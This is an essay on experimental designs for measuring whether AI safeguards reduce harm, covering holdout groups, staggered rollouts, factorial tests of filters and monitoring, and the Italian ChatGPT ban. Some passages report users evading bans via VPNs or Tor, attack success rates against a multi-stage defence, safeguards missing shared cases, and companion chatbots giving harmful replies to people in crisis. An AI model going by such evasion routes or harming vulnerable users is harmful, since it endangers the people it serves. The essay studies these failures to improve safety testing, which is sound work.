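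Emotional dependence on chatbots, harmful everyday advice and accidents with AI agents at work are probably common enough to study by experiment. If one company in ten had a costly accident each year, about 640 companies per group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. Fraud is near the limit of what can be studied, because the FBI's 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025 amount to about one for every 15,000 Americans, though many victims never complain. Deaths linked to chatbots are probably too rare for any but the largest AI companies to study, and attacks with biological weapons are far too rare for anyone to study.

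Existing studies are much smaller. The Kenyan trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 40% or more in treatment failures. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a 45-user test of a tool that alerts chatbot users to possible risks. That may be enough users to learn whether people find the alerts annoying, but at a rate of one harm per 10,000 people, only 0.0045 harms would be expected among 45 users.

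A company with enough users can withhold a bundle of safety techniques from a small group and compare that group with everyone else. The large group then adds almost no random error, so the small one needs only half as many people as the formula gives. Spotify's *Holdout group* uses the example of withholding changes from 2% of 10 million users, or 200,000 people. With one harm per 10,000 people, a test of that size could detect a fall in harm only if it was about 63% or more. A service with 800 million users that withheld the bundle from 1% of them could detect a fall of 10%, but this would leave 8 million people less protected.

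### Releasing safeguards in random order

A company that plans to give everyone a safeguard can still test its effect by choosing at random who gets it first. The groups still waiting for it serve as a comparison. This works if the company keeps to the random order, the harm appears before the next group gets the safeguard, and the early groups don't affect the later ones.

A well-known example is Facebook, which opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, although not in random order. Luca Braghieri and colleagues reported in 2022 that students' mental health worsened slightly when Facebook reached their college, compared with that of students at colleges that didn't have it yet.

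A safeguard's effect may grow over time, so it matters when the effect is measured. Before the Kenyan trial, the clinic network Penda Health introduced AI Consult to half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The effect became stronger once managers encouraged them to use it, so a comparison in the first few weeks would have understated the benefit. Even then, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

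### Testing combinations

A factorial experiment tests several techniques by adding and removing them in every combination. With two techniques, it needs four groups. The table gives invented numbers of harms per million users.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 70 |
| Filter | 60 | 50 |

The filter prevents 40 harms without monitoring and 20 with it. The interaction is the difference between those effects:

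(50 − 70) − (60 − 100) = 20.

Only part of this interaction comes from shared weaknesses. Even if the two techniques failed independently, monitoring would leave fewer harms for the filter to prevent. The filter lets through 60% of harms and monitoring lets through 70%, so together they would let through 42%, or 42 harms per million, which would make the interaction 12. The other eight harms in the interaction are a sign that the techniques tend to miss the same cases.

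Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. In this example, a study of about 2.4 million people could detect the filter's average effect, but detecting the interaction would take about 22 million. The number of groups also doubles with each additional technique, so ten techniques require 1,024 groups. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) suggests testing a carefully chosen subset for this reason. This usually means assuming that interactions among three or more techniques are negligible, which is risky if one condition can defeat all the techniques.

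Developers can easily run factorial tests on models because each trial takes seconds of computing time. *SafeBehavior* (2025) tested a three-stage defence that infers the user's intent, checks the model's answer and revises it. Attacks succeeded 6%, 3% and 10% of the time against the individual stages, and almost never against most pairs of stages. *SafeBehavior* attributes this to synergy, but the rates for pairs would also be near zero if the stages worked independently.

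Factorial experiments on people are rarer. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. For the same amount of use, people with the voice versions ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, but this advantage faded with heavier use. Loneliness also fell a little overall, but because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something like the season caused the fall.

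### Encouraging people to adopt a safeguard

Researchers can also encourage a randomly chosen group of people to adopt a safeguard while leaving everyone free to use it or not, so nobody is denied it. The American tax authority did this for health insurance by sending letters. The method works if the encouragement persuades enough people and reduces harm only by increasing adoption.

An experiment with internet users in China shows why both conditions matter. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) summarises the experiment, in which Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen people a tool for getting around censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information, but when Chen and Yang also encouraged them to use the tool, their political knowledge and beliefs changed. However, if encouragement to use an AI safeguard includes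 a lesson on its risks, the lesson might reduce harm by itself, and researchers would wrongly credit the safeguard.

Dilution also means that if encouragement raises adoption by only ten percentage points, the sample has to be 100 times as big. The earlier example would then need 400 million people in each group, or 800 million in total, which is as many as used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. The result would apply only to people whom encouragement can persuade, and these probably don't include many criminals.

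### Bans, outages and policy changes

Sometimes a law, an outage or a company's decision creates a natural experiment by changing who can use an AI system. Comparing a group affected by the change with one that wasn't relies on the same assumption as the studies of the Medicaid expansions, that harm would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. A safeguard that a company introduces after a sudden rise in harm is a poor candidate for this comparison, because harm might have fallen anyway.

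On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. This was the only significant result among eight comparisons for those two days, so it may have been luck.

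The evidence on evasion of the ban is more useful for AI safety. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, rose in Italy after the ban, as did use of the anonymity software Tor. *Beyond Code* (2025) limits its analysis to the ban's first week to reduce this problem. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available, so the ban shows the effect of losing one AI product rather than AI in general.

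Compliance can also be low when a law lasts longer. Australia bans children under 16 from social media, but the Becker Friedman Institute reports that only about 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds in a 2026 survey complied. If the ban affects only those who comply, a study of its effect on the whole age group would need about 14 times as many people as it would with full compliance.

Character.AI, which offers chats with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Researchers could use this restriction as another test by comparing how the well-being of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds changed after that date, provided that few of the younger users lied about their age.

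The result would depend on where the teenagers went. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations about a personal crisis and counted replies with warning signs of harm. Three Character.AI characters produced at least five such signs in 85 to 93% of conversations, compared with 83% for Grok 4.3 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. A teenager who switched to Claude would probably be safer, but one who switched to Grok might be no better off. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that some adults recreated their AI companions on another platform in response to new restrictions.

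### Ethics, data and changing models

In the example with 4 million people per group, the comparison group would suffer 400 harms and the protected group 320, so the experiment would leave 80 people to suffer harm that the safeguards could have prevented. That might be acceptable for minor harms if nobody knows whether the bundle works, but not for deaths if there is good evidence that it does. Random-order release is easier to defend when a company can't protect everyone at once. Researchers can also give everyone the current safeguards and test stricter ones on half, though this measures only the added effect of the stricter ones. An independent committee should be able to stop either kind of trial early, as happened in the CAST trial of heart drugs.

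Researchers can easily get consent for some studies, but not for a study of misuse. In the trial reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT obtained ethics approval and participants' consent, and paid each participant $100. Criminals would not volunteer for a study of misuse, and their victims couldn't consent to it. A company would have to assign safeguards to users without asking them, and would knowingly leave some criminals with fewer obstacles.

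Breza and colleagues took the risk of harm seriously even though their messages only encouraged people to stay home. After some hostile comments at Thanksgiving, they dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties from the Christmas campaign in case the messages provoked people into travelling more.

Another obstacle is that companies control the data, and only the company that runs a system can randomise its safeguards. In the 2020 election study, 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and Meta owned all the measuring tools. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but the project's own independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". The study also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Similarly, an AI company that uses the same classifier to block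 harmful answers and to count them would not count the ones the classifier misses. Outside researchers could avoid this by getting the list of who received which safeguards and measuring harm themselves, through surveys or health records.

AI systems also change faster than researchers can finish a trial. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. By the time its results came out in summer 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), much better models were available. Companies can also update a model during a study. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) notes that companies present such updates as ordinary product development, though users of AI companions may feel that the companion has become someone else. If an update reaches both groups at once, the comparison is still fair, but the update can change how well the safeguards work. Trial results would therefore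 stay relevant longer if researchers tested a policy, such as always using the company's strictest current filter, instead of one version of a filter.

Medicine's reporting standards would help readers judge such trials. CONSORT lists what researchers should report about a finished trial, and SPIRIT lists what they should include in the plan they publish beforehand. AI safety has no agreed equivalent for trials with people, though some people have proposed borrowing both. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the CONSORT diagram lets readers see that the main analysis left out 1,244 of the 10,591 eligible patients who had consented, some of them because clinicians from both groups had treated them. Agweyu and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis, but a strict one would have included those patients.

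### Disasters that must never happen

No experiment of this kind can test a technique against a global catastrophe. If a user in the comparison group started a pandemic, it would infect people in both groups, so the unit of assignment would have to be the whole world. Suppose AI misuse has a 1% yearly chance of causing such a pandemic and a safeguard halves it. By the formula, a one-year trial would need about 6,400 worlds in each group, with around 64 pandemics expected in the comparison group.

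Researchers can still run trials on earlier steps, such as beginners' laboratory work, and simulate the rest. Holtz built a simulation of the rental site Airbnb in which he lowered some hosts' prices. He could also lower everyone's prices to see the true effect, then check how far different experiments were from it. Assigning groups of competing hosts together reduced the error by as much as 62%.

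Researchers could use a similar simulation of AI misuse to work out how many people a trial needs, or how far off the trial's result would be if half of the blocked users switched to another system. They couldn't use it to learn how many real users would switch, because they have to supply that number themselves. Simulated attackers also try only the methods that their designers or the underlying models come up with. Simulations can therefore expose weaknesses worth fixing, but a real attacker may still get past a safeguard that succeeds in them by using a method nobody simulated.
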